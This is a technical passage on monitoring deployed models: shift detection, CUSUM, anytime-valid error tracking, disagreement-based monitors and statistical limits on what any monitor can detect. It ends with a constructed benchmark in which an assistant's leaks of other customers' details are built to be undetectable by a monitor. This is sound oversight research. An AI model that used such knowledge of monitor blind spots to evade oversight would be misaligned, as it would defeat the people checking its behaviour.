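Without labels, a monitor can detect changes in the inputs but not their effect on accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that a monitor without new labels can work out the new accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possibility for P′(y|x), the new distribution of answers given inputs. This holds even if the monitor knows exactly the old distribution of inputs and answers and the new distribution of inputs.

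For example, suppose a filter marks every message with a link as spam. At first, half of all messages are spam, and links appear in 90% of spam and 30% of other messages. Later, the share of messages with links rises from 60% to 78%. Two explanations fit this rise equally well.

| | At first | Spam became more common | Links became more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a link | 60% | 78% | 78% |
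| Messages that are spam | 50% | 80% | 61% |
| Spam among messages with a link | 75% | 92% | 75% |
| Filter's error rate | 20% | 14% | 22% |

The middle column assumes label shift (each class of message looks the same as before), and the last column assumes covariate shift (a given message is as likely to be spam as before). The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, but the filter has improved in one and got worse in the other. Garg and colleagues conclude from a similar example that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

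Each positive result therefore depends on an assumption that unlabelled data cannot confirm. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) detects changes without labels by assuming label shift. Reweighting old labelled cases to match the new inputs assumes covariate shift instead. Real shifts may satisfy neither assumption, for example when an infection spreads and its symptoms change at the same time.

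Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method called average thresholded confidence. It uses old labelled data to find the confidence threshold at which the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate. It then estimates the new error rate as the share of new cases below that threshold. If a model is wrong on 10% of old cases, and 10% of old cases have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 18% of new cases fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 18%. On image and language benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that the same threshold works for both old and new cases. After the change in the tax rate, the confidence values would be the same as before, so the estimate would not change either.

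Theorists have found similar limits for out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising single inputs from classes absent from training. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) give a necessary condition for learning this task and prove that learning is impossible in several settings. The training data contain no examples of the unknown classes, which can be very diverse. Fang and colleagues also note that some conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

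Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the theory is much more pessimistic than experience with such detectors. They turn several of the negative results into positive ones by relaxing the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size to be enough for every problem in a class. Non-uniform learnability lets the required size depend on the problem, so a developer may not know in advance how much data is enough. Neither paper helps with the tax example, where no input is unusual.

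### Delay and false alarms

A monitor that runs indefinitely on a stream of data will usually raise a false alarm eventually, so statisticians describe it by two averages. The mean time between false alarms, or average run length, is the average number of observations until an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the average number of observations between a change and the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold lengthens both.

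The standard rule for this problem is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. CUSUM assumes that observations are independent and that their distribution changes from a known P0 to a known P1.

1. Start with a total of zero.
2. For each observation x, add ln(P1(x)/P0(x)), the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.
3. If the total is negative, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h.

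In the four-value example, value 4 adds 2.71, value 3 adds 1.32, value 2 adds nothing and value 1 subtracts 1.25. The table shows an invented stream with h = 9.21, where the change comes after the fourth observation.

| Observation | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.71 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.71 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.03 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.78 |
| 9 | 4 | 5.48 |
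| 10 | 3 | 6.81 |
| 11 | 2 | 6.81 |
| 12 | 4 | 9.51, alarm |

The third step keeps the total from falling so low during a long quiet period that later evidence of a change would take longer to raise it to h. It also amounts to starting a new test at every observation, because the total reaches h exactly when the likelihood ratios since some starting point multiply to at least eʰ. If nothing has changed, a test with a fixed starting point has a probability of at most e⁻ʰ of ever reaching that level. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) cites Gary Lorden's 1971 result that, in this construction, if each test has a probability of at most δ of ever raising a false alarm, the mean time between false alarms is at least 1/δ. A threshold of h = ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21 is therefore enough for a mean of at least 10,000 observations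 between false alarms.

The delay depends on how fast the total rises after the change. Its average rise per observation is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P1‖P0) = the sum over x of P1(x) ln(P1(x)/P0(x)),

which is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart. A total that starts near zero and rises by this amount per observation reaches ln γ after about

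delay ≈ ln γ / KL(P1‖P0),

where γ is the mean time between false alarms. Lorden proved that for large γ no rule can have a much shorter delay in the worst case.

In the four-value example the KL divergence is 0.958, so if every observation follows P1 after the change, the delay is about 10 observations. With the shifted P0 from the earlier example, in which normal cases look more like failures, the divergence falls to 0.268 and the delay rises to about 34. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.4 observations to the delay in the original example and 8.6 in the shifted one. The formula is rough when each observation provides little evidence. Setting h = ln γ then gives far fewer false alarms than the target allows, and an operator can use simulation to find a lower threshold that shortens the delay.

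CUSUM alone does not distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. Suppose the operator sets it up with the original P0, and the normal cases then shift to the new P0 without any failures. The total still drifts downwards on average, but so weakly that it would reach 9.21 roughly every hundred observations instead of every 10,000.

Most deteriorations are less drastic than a switch in which every case becomes a failure. If the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the KL divergence per checked answer is 0.0207. A label-free alarm uses only the four-value view, so it has to detect a change from a mixture with 5% failures to one with 10%. If P0 and P1 are unchanged, the divergence between those mixtures is 0.0037. When false alarms have to be very rare, the label-free alarm needs about 5.6 times as many cases as an alarm that counts errors in checked answers, and it also relies on label shift.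 An operator who can check more than about one answer in six would do better to count errors directly.

### Tracking the error rate with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas test directly for harmful shifts when some correct answers become available, immediately or after a delay. Their method does not require knowing P0 or P1.

1. Before deployment, use labelled cases to calculate an upper confidence limit U on the old error rate. The chance that the true rate exceeds U is at most δ₁.
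2. During deployment, calculate a lower confidence limit L on the average error rate so far, updating it as labels arrive. The chance that L is ever above the true average is at most δ₂.
3. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U plus a tolerance, such as five percentage points.

If both limits hold and the average error rate has stayed within the tolerance, L cannot exceed U plus the tolerance. A false alarm can therefore occur only if at least one limit fails, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including gradual drift, as long as the cases are independent and the measured loss is bounded.

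The lower limit has to be anytime-valid, meaning that it holds at all times simultaneously, however often the operator looks. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested an ordinary 90% limit by recalculating it repeatedly on simulated streams of up to 1,000 observations. At any single time, the limit was wrong in about 10% of streams, as intended, but the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

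Two experiments with corrupted images show how the method separates harmful from harmless shifts. In the first, a network trained on clean handwritten digits received digits that had been blurred, overlaid with a zigzag, or moved within the image. All three changes are easy to see, and moving the digits looks the mildest to a human reader, but only that change consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of ten points. In the second, a model returned a set of possible labels for each photograph. Only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently made the sets miss the right label too often. A test for any change in the inputs could have raised an alarm in every case.

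The method can react slowly to a harmful shift or miss it altogether. In a simulation with 1,000 old labelled cases and a tolerance of 5 points, U was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. Any rise in the error rate of more than 5 points counted as harmful, but a rise of between 5 and 7.5 points might never set off the alarm.

Averaging errors since deployment also delays the detection of a late change. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% for its first 10,000 cases and 15% after that. With a tolerance of five points, the average crosses the limit of 10% only after another 10,000 cases, even if the operator knows every error. Starting a new test at every case avoids this delay but weakens the guarantee against false alarms. A single test has a probability of at most δ of ever raising a false alarm, while Lorden's result for the repeated tests guarantees only a mean time between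 false alarms of at least 1/δ cases.

### Combining a few labels with an automatic judge

Labels are expensive, so an operator might have another model judge the answers. A judge can be wrong, however, and its errors may change along with the traffic. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of true labels at every step to correct the judge. Their estimate of the error rate is

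judged error rate on unlabelled cases + (true error rate on labelled cases − judged error rate on labelled cases).

If the judge finds errors in 8% of the unlabelled cases and 7% of the labelled cases, but the true error rate among the labelled cases is 12%, the estimate is 8 + (12 − 7) = 13%. The judge's bias cancels out on average, even if the judge is very poor. Zhang and colleagues use this estimate in the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which keeps the same guarantee against false alarms. The impossibility proof does not apply to this method, because a change in the tax rate would show up among the labelled cases.

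A good judge makes the estimate less variable, so the lower confidence limit rises sooner. The method gives the judge a weight based on how well its verdicts matched the true labels at earlier steps. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth should get a weight near zero, and the method then relies on the labels alone.

Zhang and colleagues compared three monitors on a stream with one labelled and fifteen unlabelled cases per step. One test used photographs with gradually increasing noise. In the other, a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered questions that became harder from step 200.

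| | Images | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate crosses the limit | step 600 | step 280 |
| Alarm with labels and a judge | about 760 | about 500 |
| Alarm with labels only | about 800 | about 530 |
| Alarm without labels | none | not reported here |

The judge shortened the delay between crossing the limit and the alarm by about 40 steps (20%) in the image test and 30 steps (12%) in the question test. The label-free monitor, a method by Schirmer and colleagues, never raised an alarm on the images. Stronger judges helped more. On the questions, the average alarm came at step 509 with a small judge, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. The gains are modest because the single true label per step still limits how fast evidence accumulates. The experiments also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would lengthen every delay.

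### Estimating errors without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapt the same alarm rule to streams without labels in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. They then use labelled data to choose a cut-off for the predicted error, so that most cases above it have high actual errors, and track the share of new cases above it.

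Suppose that 10% of cases in the labelled data have high errors, and the cut-off flags 7% of all cases correctly and 1.5% wrongly. The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the average share of wrongly flagged cases in the stream so far never exceeds that 1.5%. Under this assumption, if 15% of new cases are flagged, at least 13.5% of new cases must have high errors. This is more than the original 10%, so the operator can conclude that the model has got worse. A shift towards inputs that look difficult but that the model handles well would break the assumption and could cause a false alarm.

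The assumption does not guarantee detection. If the new tax rate only turns right answers into wrong ones, the share of wrongly flagged cases cannot rise, so the assumption holds. But the share of cases above the cut-off stays at 8.5%, so the alarm is no more likely to go off than before. A monitor can therefore have a valid limit on false alarms and still detect the change no better than chance.

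Amoukou and colleagues tested the cut-offs on four data sets about house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. They removed most of the training data for certain subgroups, so that the main model did badly on them, and gradually brought those subgroups back. The error predictors were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in error, yet the cut-offs caught 40% to 90% of high-error cases. In the new data, wrong flags almost always made up less than 25% of all flags, though the share sometimes reached 40%. These results support the assumption for shifts in which neglected subgroups return. The experiment selected cases by their inputs, so it did not test a change in the correct answers.

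### Disagreement between models

Another sign that a deployed model may have got worse is disagreement on new inputs between models that agree on familiar ones. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses this disagreement in a monitor called D3M.

1. Train a classifier whose last layer represents a range of plausible weights instead of a single set.
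2. Take many batches of held-out inputs from the original population. For each batch, sample alternative predictions from the last layer and record the largest share of inputs on which any alternative disagrees with the main prediction.
3. In deployment, calculate the same number for a batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if it is above, say, the 90th percentile of the recorded numbers.

This gives a false-alarm rate of about 10% per batch on the original population. The monitor needs neither labels nor the training data once the model is in use.

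The theory concerns an idealised version that searches all classifiers with a low error rate on the original data. It assumes that the correct answer to any given input never changes, which excludes the tax example. If the classifiers searched include the correct rule, disagreement always rises when the model's error rate rises, because the correct rule then disagrees with the model more often.

Nguyen and colleagues also present a converse lemma, under which a rise in disagreement implies a rise in error, but no actual shift can meet its condition. The lemma requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between old and new inputs and ε is a small error rate. Whether two fixed classifiers disagree depends only on the input, so the probability that they disagree can rise by at most κ. A model may also be right about unfamiliar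 inputs on which other plausible classifiers disagree with it, and D3M could then raise an alarm over a harmless shift. The paper's guarantee against false alarms covers only shifts under which no accurate alternative classifier disagrees with the model more than before.

The idealised monitor can also fail to detect that a model has got worse. It compares the largest disagreement on new inputs with the largest on old ones, and the largest may stay the same or fall even when an alternative classifier disagrees more than before. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the detection rate is then only of the order of the false-alarm rate, however many inputs the monitor checks. They recommend training a more accurate model to make this situation less likely.

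The experiments used three data sets on which models are known to get worse: heart disease records from different hospitals, a re-created version of the CIFAR-10 image set, and tissue slides from different hospitals. The table gives detection rates for batches of 10 and 50 inputs at a false-alarm level of 10%. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data during deployment. The two-sample test trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

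| Monitor | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | CIFAR, 10 | CIFAR, 50 | Slides, 10 | Slides, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Detectron | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Two-sample test | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.59 |

D3M comes close to Detectron on most of these tests and stores less data, but its results vary more. On the heart records with batches of 50, the standard deviation over ten runs was 0.33. The two-sample test was best on those records but no better than random alarms on CIFAR, where the changes to the images were too subtle for it to detect.

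Nguyen and colleagues used hospital admissions to test D3M on harmless shift. They trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance hardly fell in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added other age groups, performance fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the other methods did. The first result suggests that D3M can avoid false alarms under ordinary drift, but one model on one hospital data set is not enough to estimate how often harmless shifts would trigger them.

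### Betting against a set of acceptable models

A developer may be able to describe acceptable behaviour as a set of probability models. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor designed to raise an alarm when observations no longer fit any model in the set. The monitor works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and stakes all their current money on each observation. Each bet has an expected payoff of at most 1 per unit staked under every acceptable model. The monitor raises an alarm when the gambler's money reaches 1/α units. If one of the acceptable models is true, the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most α.

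In one of their examples, an agent tries to step to the right, and the acceptable models give it a success probability between 65% and 85%. A bet that pays 1.1 for a success and 0.4 for a failure is fair, since its expected payoff under these models is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. If wind raises the true success probability to 95%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.045 per step on average. With α = 5%, the wealth has to reach 20 to raise an alarm, which takes about ln 20/0.045 ≈ 67 steps. With the best possible bet, the logarithm grows at a rate equal to the KL divergence between the true distribution and the nearest acceptable one. That is 0.051 here, so the alarm takes about 59 steps. The formula for this delay, ln(1/α) divided by the KL divergence, resembles the one for CUSUM, with 1/α in place of the mean time between false alarms.

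The figure of 67 steps applies if the wind blows from the start. If the true success probability is 75% for the first 100 steps, the same bet shrinks the wealth to about one ten-millionth, and the alarm then takes about 420 steps after the wind begins. CUSUM avoids such losses by resetting its total to zero. One of the constructions that Kurečka and colleagues study can reduce them. When the gambler's own estimate lies within the acceptable set, it places a bet that leaves the wealth unchanged whatever the outcome.

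A monitor also has to learn which bets to place, and this delays the alarm. On a longer version of the windy line, a monitor that knew the true probabilities raised the alarm after about 130 steps. One that learned from the agent's position took about 350 steps, and one that learned each transition separately took about 2,100. Kurečka and colleagues also ran their monitors on 925 combinations of environment and model. The false alarm rate stayed below the 5% limit in all 148 combinations where the model was correct. Their general-purpose monitor missed the mismatch in 5.0% of the runs where a monitor with full knowledge detected one, while two earlier designs missed it in 15.8% and 21.5%.

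Detection also depends on which data the monitor receives. On the windy line, the wind made moves in one direction more reliable and moves in the other less reliable. When the agent moved left and right equally often, these effects cancelled out, so a monitor that received only the predicted probability of each outcome, and not its direction, could not detect the wind.

These tests detect any departure from the acceptable models, even a harmless one, as in the example above, where the wind made steps to the right more reliable. An operator with labels can make the test respond only to harm by defining the acceptable set as all error rates up to 10%. A bet that multiplies the stake by 1.5 after a wrong answer and by 0.944 after a right one is fair at a 10% error rate. If the true error rate is 15% from the start, the test raises an alarm after about 245 checked answers. The chance of it ever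 raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

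## Estimating the bound from a finite sample

The envelope depends on P0 and P1, and developers seldom know either distribution. They usually have a sample of cases labelled as failures or as normal. With enough labelled cases, a developer can establish a lower bound on the envelope. Establishing an upper bound is much harder and requires assumptions about the distributions.

### A monitor's curve as a lower estimate

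A developer can train a monitor on some of the cases and measure its ROC curve on the rest. Apart from sampling error, this held-out curve cannot rise above the envelope. It can lie far below the envelope if the monitor failed to learn a real difference between the classes.

*Bayesian Classification and Feature Selection from Finite Data Sets* (Coetzee, Lawrence and Giles, 2000) gives an example in which the view takes one of four values. The example uses a sample of 40 cases from each class and ranks the values by their likelihood ratios in that sample.

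| Value | P0 | P1 | True ratio | Normal cases drawn | Failures drawn | Ratio in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 6 | 18 | 3.00 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.40 | 13 | 10 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 9 | 7 | 0.78 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 12 | 5 | 0.42 |

By chance, C ranks just ahead of B in these 80 cases. A monitor that raises an alarm on A and C has a detection rate of 62.5% and a false-alarm rate of 37.5% on this sample, which is slightly above the envelope. Its true detection rate is 45% and its true false-alarm rate is 35%, at which the envelope allows a detection rate of 58%.

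Coetzee and colleagues then added binary features that were pure noise. These left the envelope unchanged, but each one doubled the number of possible combinations of feature values. For each number of features, they built a monitor from 1,024 cases of each class, tested it on 2,048 new cases of each class, and repeated this 4,000 times. As the number of features grew, the curve on the training cases rose above the envelope, while the curve on new cases fell towards the diagonal. A developer who saw only the curve on new cases might conclude that failures were almost undetectable, although the performance of the best possible monitor had not changed.

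The number of features does not affect how accurately a developer can measure a given monitor. With 1,024 failures, the measured detection rate is within about 2.5 percentage points of the true one nine times in ten. Finding the right monitor is harder, because in the worst case the sample needed to guarantee the correct ranking grows exponentially with the number of features. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) derived lower limits on the error of any method that uses training data to pick a rule from a given class. Some of these limits apply even when the class contains a rule that makes no errors.

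Unlabelled cases can make estimates of a given monitor's performance more precise. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) estimates the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the AUROC by combining a few true labels with another model's predicted labels, much as Zhang and colleagues did for the error rate. With the best weight on the predicted labels, the variance in large samples is never higher than with the true labels alone. If there are ten unlabelled cases for each labelled one, and the effects of the predicted and true labels on the estimate have a correlation of 0.8, the estimate is as precise as one from 2.4 times as many true labels alone.

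### Choosing the best of many curves

A developer who tests many monitors on one test set and reports the best curve tends to overstate that monitor's performance. Suppose all the monitors perform at chance, their scores are independent, and the test set has 100 failures and 100 normal cases. Each AUROC then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The highest AUROC averages about 0.58 among 20 monitors, 0.60 among 100 and 0.63 among 1,000. Picking the best monitor separately at each false-alarm rate overstates the result further, because the developer makes a new choice at each rate. The developer can avoid this bias by choosing a monitor on one set of cases and measuring its performance on another.

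Devroye (1988), in *Automatic Pattern Recognition*, used inequalities that hold for any distribution to limit how far the chosen rule can fall short of the best candidate. In a simple version, k candidates face n independent test cases. With probability 1 − δ, every measured error rate is within

√(ln(2k/δ)/(2n))

of the true one, and the chosen rule is within twice that distance of the best candidate. For δ = 5% and 1,000 cases, the distance is 5.8 percentage points with 20 candidates and 7.3 with 1,000. This compares the chosen rule only with the other candidates. If they all miss the same kind of failure, the best of them may still be far below the envelope.

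### Upper limits from divergences

An f-divergence measures how much two distributions differ by averaging a convex function of their likelihood ratio. Total variation distance (TV), the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and one minus the Hellinger affinity ρ are examples. Mullhaupt and Peng prove that any f-divergence between P1 and P0 limits the error rates that monitors can reach, and the proof for the affinity is short.

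1. Split the sum of √(P0(x)P1(x)) that defines ρ into the values that set off an alarm and those that do not.
2. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the first part is at most √(FD) and the second is at most √((1 − F)(1 − D)).
3. Every monitor therefore satisfies √(FD) + √((1 − F)(1 − D)) ≥ ρ.

Solving for the detection rate gives D ≤ sin²(arcsin √F + arccos ρ), as long as the angle in brackets is below 90 degrees. The limit also holds for monitors that randomise. The table applies three divergences to the original four-value example, where TV is 0.5, ρ is 0.807 and the KL divergence is 0.958.

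| False-alarm rate | Envelope | Limit from TV | Limit from ρ | Limit from KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

No single divergence is best everywhere. All three limits hold at once, so a developer can use the lowest at each false-alarm rate.

These limits use the exact distributions. A developer who has only a sample must estimate the divergence, and underestimating it is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the estimation method misses a difference between the classes, the limit comes out too low and a better monitor could exceed it. An overestimate only makes the limit less useful. In Coetzee and colleagues' sample of 80 cases, for example, the estimated affinity is 0.937, while the true affinity is 0.964. The error raises the limit on the detection rate at 15% false alarms from 38% to 47%, and the envelope there is only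 30%.

### Estimating the lowest possible error

The Bayes error rate is the lowest share of cases that any rule can misclassify at a given prevalence π. A monitor misclassifies a share (1 − π)F + π(1 − D) of all cases. If the lowest possible share is R, every monitor satisfies

D ≤ 1 − R/π + F(1 − π)/π.

In the four-value example with equally common classes, R is 25%, and the formula gives D ≤ 0.5 + F, which is the limit from TV. Any other prevalence π gives the same line as the earlier weight γ = (1 − π)/π on false alarms. But at a prevalence of 1%, the rule with the fewest errors never raises an alarm, so R is 1% and the limit is D ≤ 99F, which rules out very little. A developer who studies rare failures should therefore estimate R on a sample in which failures are more common than in real traffic.

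*Convergence Rates for Empirical Estimation of Binary Classification Bounds* (2018) explains that R is hard to estimate because its formula takes the smaller of two densities at every point, which creates sharp corners. Researchers therefore look for limits on R based on smoother quantities, such as the Henze-Penrose divergence. They can estimate this divergence by joining all the cases into the shortest possible tree and counting the links between a failure and a normal case.

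If the classes are equally common, the share of such links approaches e, the chance that two cases with the same view belong to different classes. R then lies between (1 − √(1 − 2e))/2 and e. In the four-value example, e is 34%, so R is between 21% and 34%. The method requires linked cases to be almost identical. In a view with many features, even the closest cases may differ in ways that matter, which can make the estimate of R far too high.

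Estimates need large samples even with few features. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation* (2025) needed at least 1,000 cases per class to meet its target of a 95% range less than 5% wide, and 2,500 with only four features. A language model's hidden state usually has thousands of features. In simulations with five features, *Meta learning of bounds on the Bayes classifier error* (2015) found that estimated lower limits on R often exceeded the true R when the sample had only 50 cases. Performance on real data is less clear. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* that earlier comparisons had mostly used synthetic data with known distributions.

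### Data with a known envelope

A developer can avoid estimating the envelope by constructing data for which it is known. Mullhaupt and Peng prove that every possible envelope belongs to some pair of distributions. If the envelope consists of straight segments, each segment becomes one value, whose probability is the segment's width under P0 and its height under P1.

Suppose a developer wants the best detection rate to be 20% at a 1% false-alarm rate and 60% at 10%. Three values are enough, with P0 = (0.01, 0.09, 0.90) and P1 = (0.20, 0.40, 0.40). The TV between these distributions is 0.5. The developer can disguise each value as a random sentence from its own list. The envelope stays the same if the lists do not overlap and the choice of sentence within a list does not depend on the class.

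Any gap between a monitor's true curve and this envelope is then due to the monitor. Experiments with constructed data can test training methods and estimators this way, but they do not measure the envelope for real failures.

### Why a sample cannot prove that failures are undetectable

In *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) prove that no estimator of the Bayes error rate converges at a guaranteed rate for all distributions. For any estimator and any proposed rate, however slow, some distribution makes the estimator's average error at least as large as that rate at infinitely many sample sizes. An estimator may still converge for every distribution, but nobody can say in advance how large a sample it needs.

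A simple example shows the difficulty. Suppose a view has a billion equally likely values, and consider two ways in which failures could arise.

- **Fixed labels.** A coin toss decides once, for each value, whether every case with that value is a failure or normal. A perfect monitor exists.
- **Random labels.** A new coin toss decides each case. No monitor can beat chance.

If a developer labels 1,000 cases, the chance that any value occurs twice is about 0.05%. Without a repeated value, the sample cannot show whether the labels are fixed or random. The lowest possible error is 0 with fixed labels and 50% with random ones, so any estimator must be off by at least about 25 percentage points on average in at least one of the two situations.

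No convergence rate for estimating the Bayes error rate holds for every distribution, so proving one requires assumptions that exclude some distributions. *Two-Sided Exponential Concentration Bounds for Bayes Error Rate and Shannon Entropy* (2013) assumes Lipschitz continuity, which limits how quickly the distributions can change between nearby views. The estimation error then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−1/4), where N is the sample size, so halving the error requires about 16 times as many cases. *Learning to Benchmark* (2019) also derives convergence rates for an estimator of the exact Bayes error rate.

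Failures may therefore be detectable even if every trained monitor did badly on a sample. To show that they are undetectable, the developer also needs an assumption such as smoothness, or an argument from how the data arise. In the tax example, the questions and answers are constructed to have the same distribution before and after the change, so the impossibility proof needs no sample. Showing that failures are detectable is easier, because it takes only one monitor that does well on enough new cases.

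### Very low false-alarm rates

As in the earlier example, 299 independent normal cases without a false alarm give a 95% upper limit of 1% on the false-alarm rate. For n such cases, solving (1 − α)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of α ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. The limit rises with each false alarm in the sample.

| False alarms in n normal cases | 95% upper limit | Normal cases needed to support a claim of 0.1% |
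|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17,000 |

A good monitor can easily fail a test of the minimum size. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms in 3,000 normal cases. To have about an 80% chance of supporting a limit of 0.1%, the developer needs about 20,000 normal cases. The same arithmetic applies to misses, so catching 100 out of 100 failures supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 3%.

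### Setting a threshold that keeps to its limit

A threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm rate in a sample will often give a higher rate in use. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 cases each. The actual false-alarm rate was above 5% for about half of the data sets. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

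Their method keeps the true rate at or below a limit α with probability at least 1 − δ.

1. Split the normal cases into two halves. Train the score on the failures and one half of the normal cases.
2. Score the n normal cases in the other half. Each of these scores is a possible threshold.
3. For each threshold, count the number m of scores above it. Calculate the probability of m or fewer false alarms in n cases if the true rate were α.
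4. Choose the lowest threshold for which this probability is at most δ.

The method needs at least ln δ/ln(1 − α) held-out normal cases, or 59 when α and δ are both 5%. The table uses α = 1% and δ = 5%. Its last column assumes that scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for normal cases and 2 for failures.

| Held-out normal cases | False alarms allowed among them | Typical detection rate |
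|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 24% |
| 500 | 1 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 35% |
| Distribution known exactly | | 37% |

With few normal cases, the developer has to set a cautious threshold and misses more failures as a result.

Tong and colleagues also propose Neyman-Pearson ROC bands, which show this uncertainty at every threshold. The horizontal axis gives the upper limit on the false-alarm rate instead of the measured rate. At each point, the band runs from a lower to an upper limit on the detection rate, which the developer calculates from failures not used for training. With δ = 5%, the true detection rate at any one threshold lies between these limits with a probability of at least 90%. The band describes a single score, so its upper edge does not limit the detection rate of other monitors.

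In one application, Tong and colleagues used data from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities around the world. Only 60 of the 6,365 records preceded the start of a mass killing by a state. Missing one of these is worse than a false alarm, so they applied the guarantee to the miss rate. Holding out half of the 60 leaves 30 cases, which cannot support a limit below 7.4% at 90% confidence, however many other records there are. For the best of three methods, the band suggested limiting the miss rate to about 20% if analysts could tolerate false alarms on up to 40% of the other records.

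### Correlated cases

The 3/n rule and the method for setting thresholds both require independent cases. Suppose a developer collects 3,000 normal prompts, 30 from each of 100 users. If one user's prompts resemble each other, they are likely to set off false alarms together. When each user contributes m prompts and false alarms on two prompts from the same user have a correlation of r, the effective sample size is about

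n/(1 + (m − 1)r).

With r = 0.1, the 3,000 prompts give about as much information as 770 independent ones. If none of them sets off an alarm, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 0.4% instead of 0.1%. Collecting more prompts from the same 100 users cannot raise the effective sample size above 100/r, or 1,000.

A sample with no false alarms gives no information about r, so the developer has to take it from other data or guess. A safer approach is to count each user as one case. If the users are independent and none of the 100 sets off an alarm, with 95% confidence at most about 3% of users would set off any false alarm in 30 prompts. The average false-alarm rate per prompt cannot exceed that share, whatever the correlation within each user's prompts. To support a limit of 0.1% this way, the developer would need prompts from about 3,000 users.

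## Experiments that compare monitors with a known bound

A monitor may perform badly because the data it sees contains too little information to separate the two classes or because it uses that information poorly. An experimenter can tell these causes apart if they know the total variation distance (TV) between the two classes in that data. The best possible balanced accuracy is 1/2 + TV/2, and any shortfall below that comes from the monitor.

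*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) built such data for a service that handles many customers at once. A user asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and an assistant states one. The monitor reads the request and the reply, and should block the reply if the detail belongs to another customer.

### Setting TV to an exact value

The test covers 40 kinds of detail, called fields. Each field has a pool of four values of the same type and format. Every session follows the same steps.

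1. Draw two different values from the field's pool at random.
2. Toss a fair coin to decide which value belongs to the user and which to another customer.
3. In a normal session, the assistant states the user's value. In a leak, it states the other customer's.

Each of the four values then appears in a quarter of normal sessions and a quarter of leaks. P0 and P1 are therefore identical, so TV is zero and no monitor that reads only one session can beat chance.

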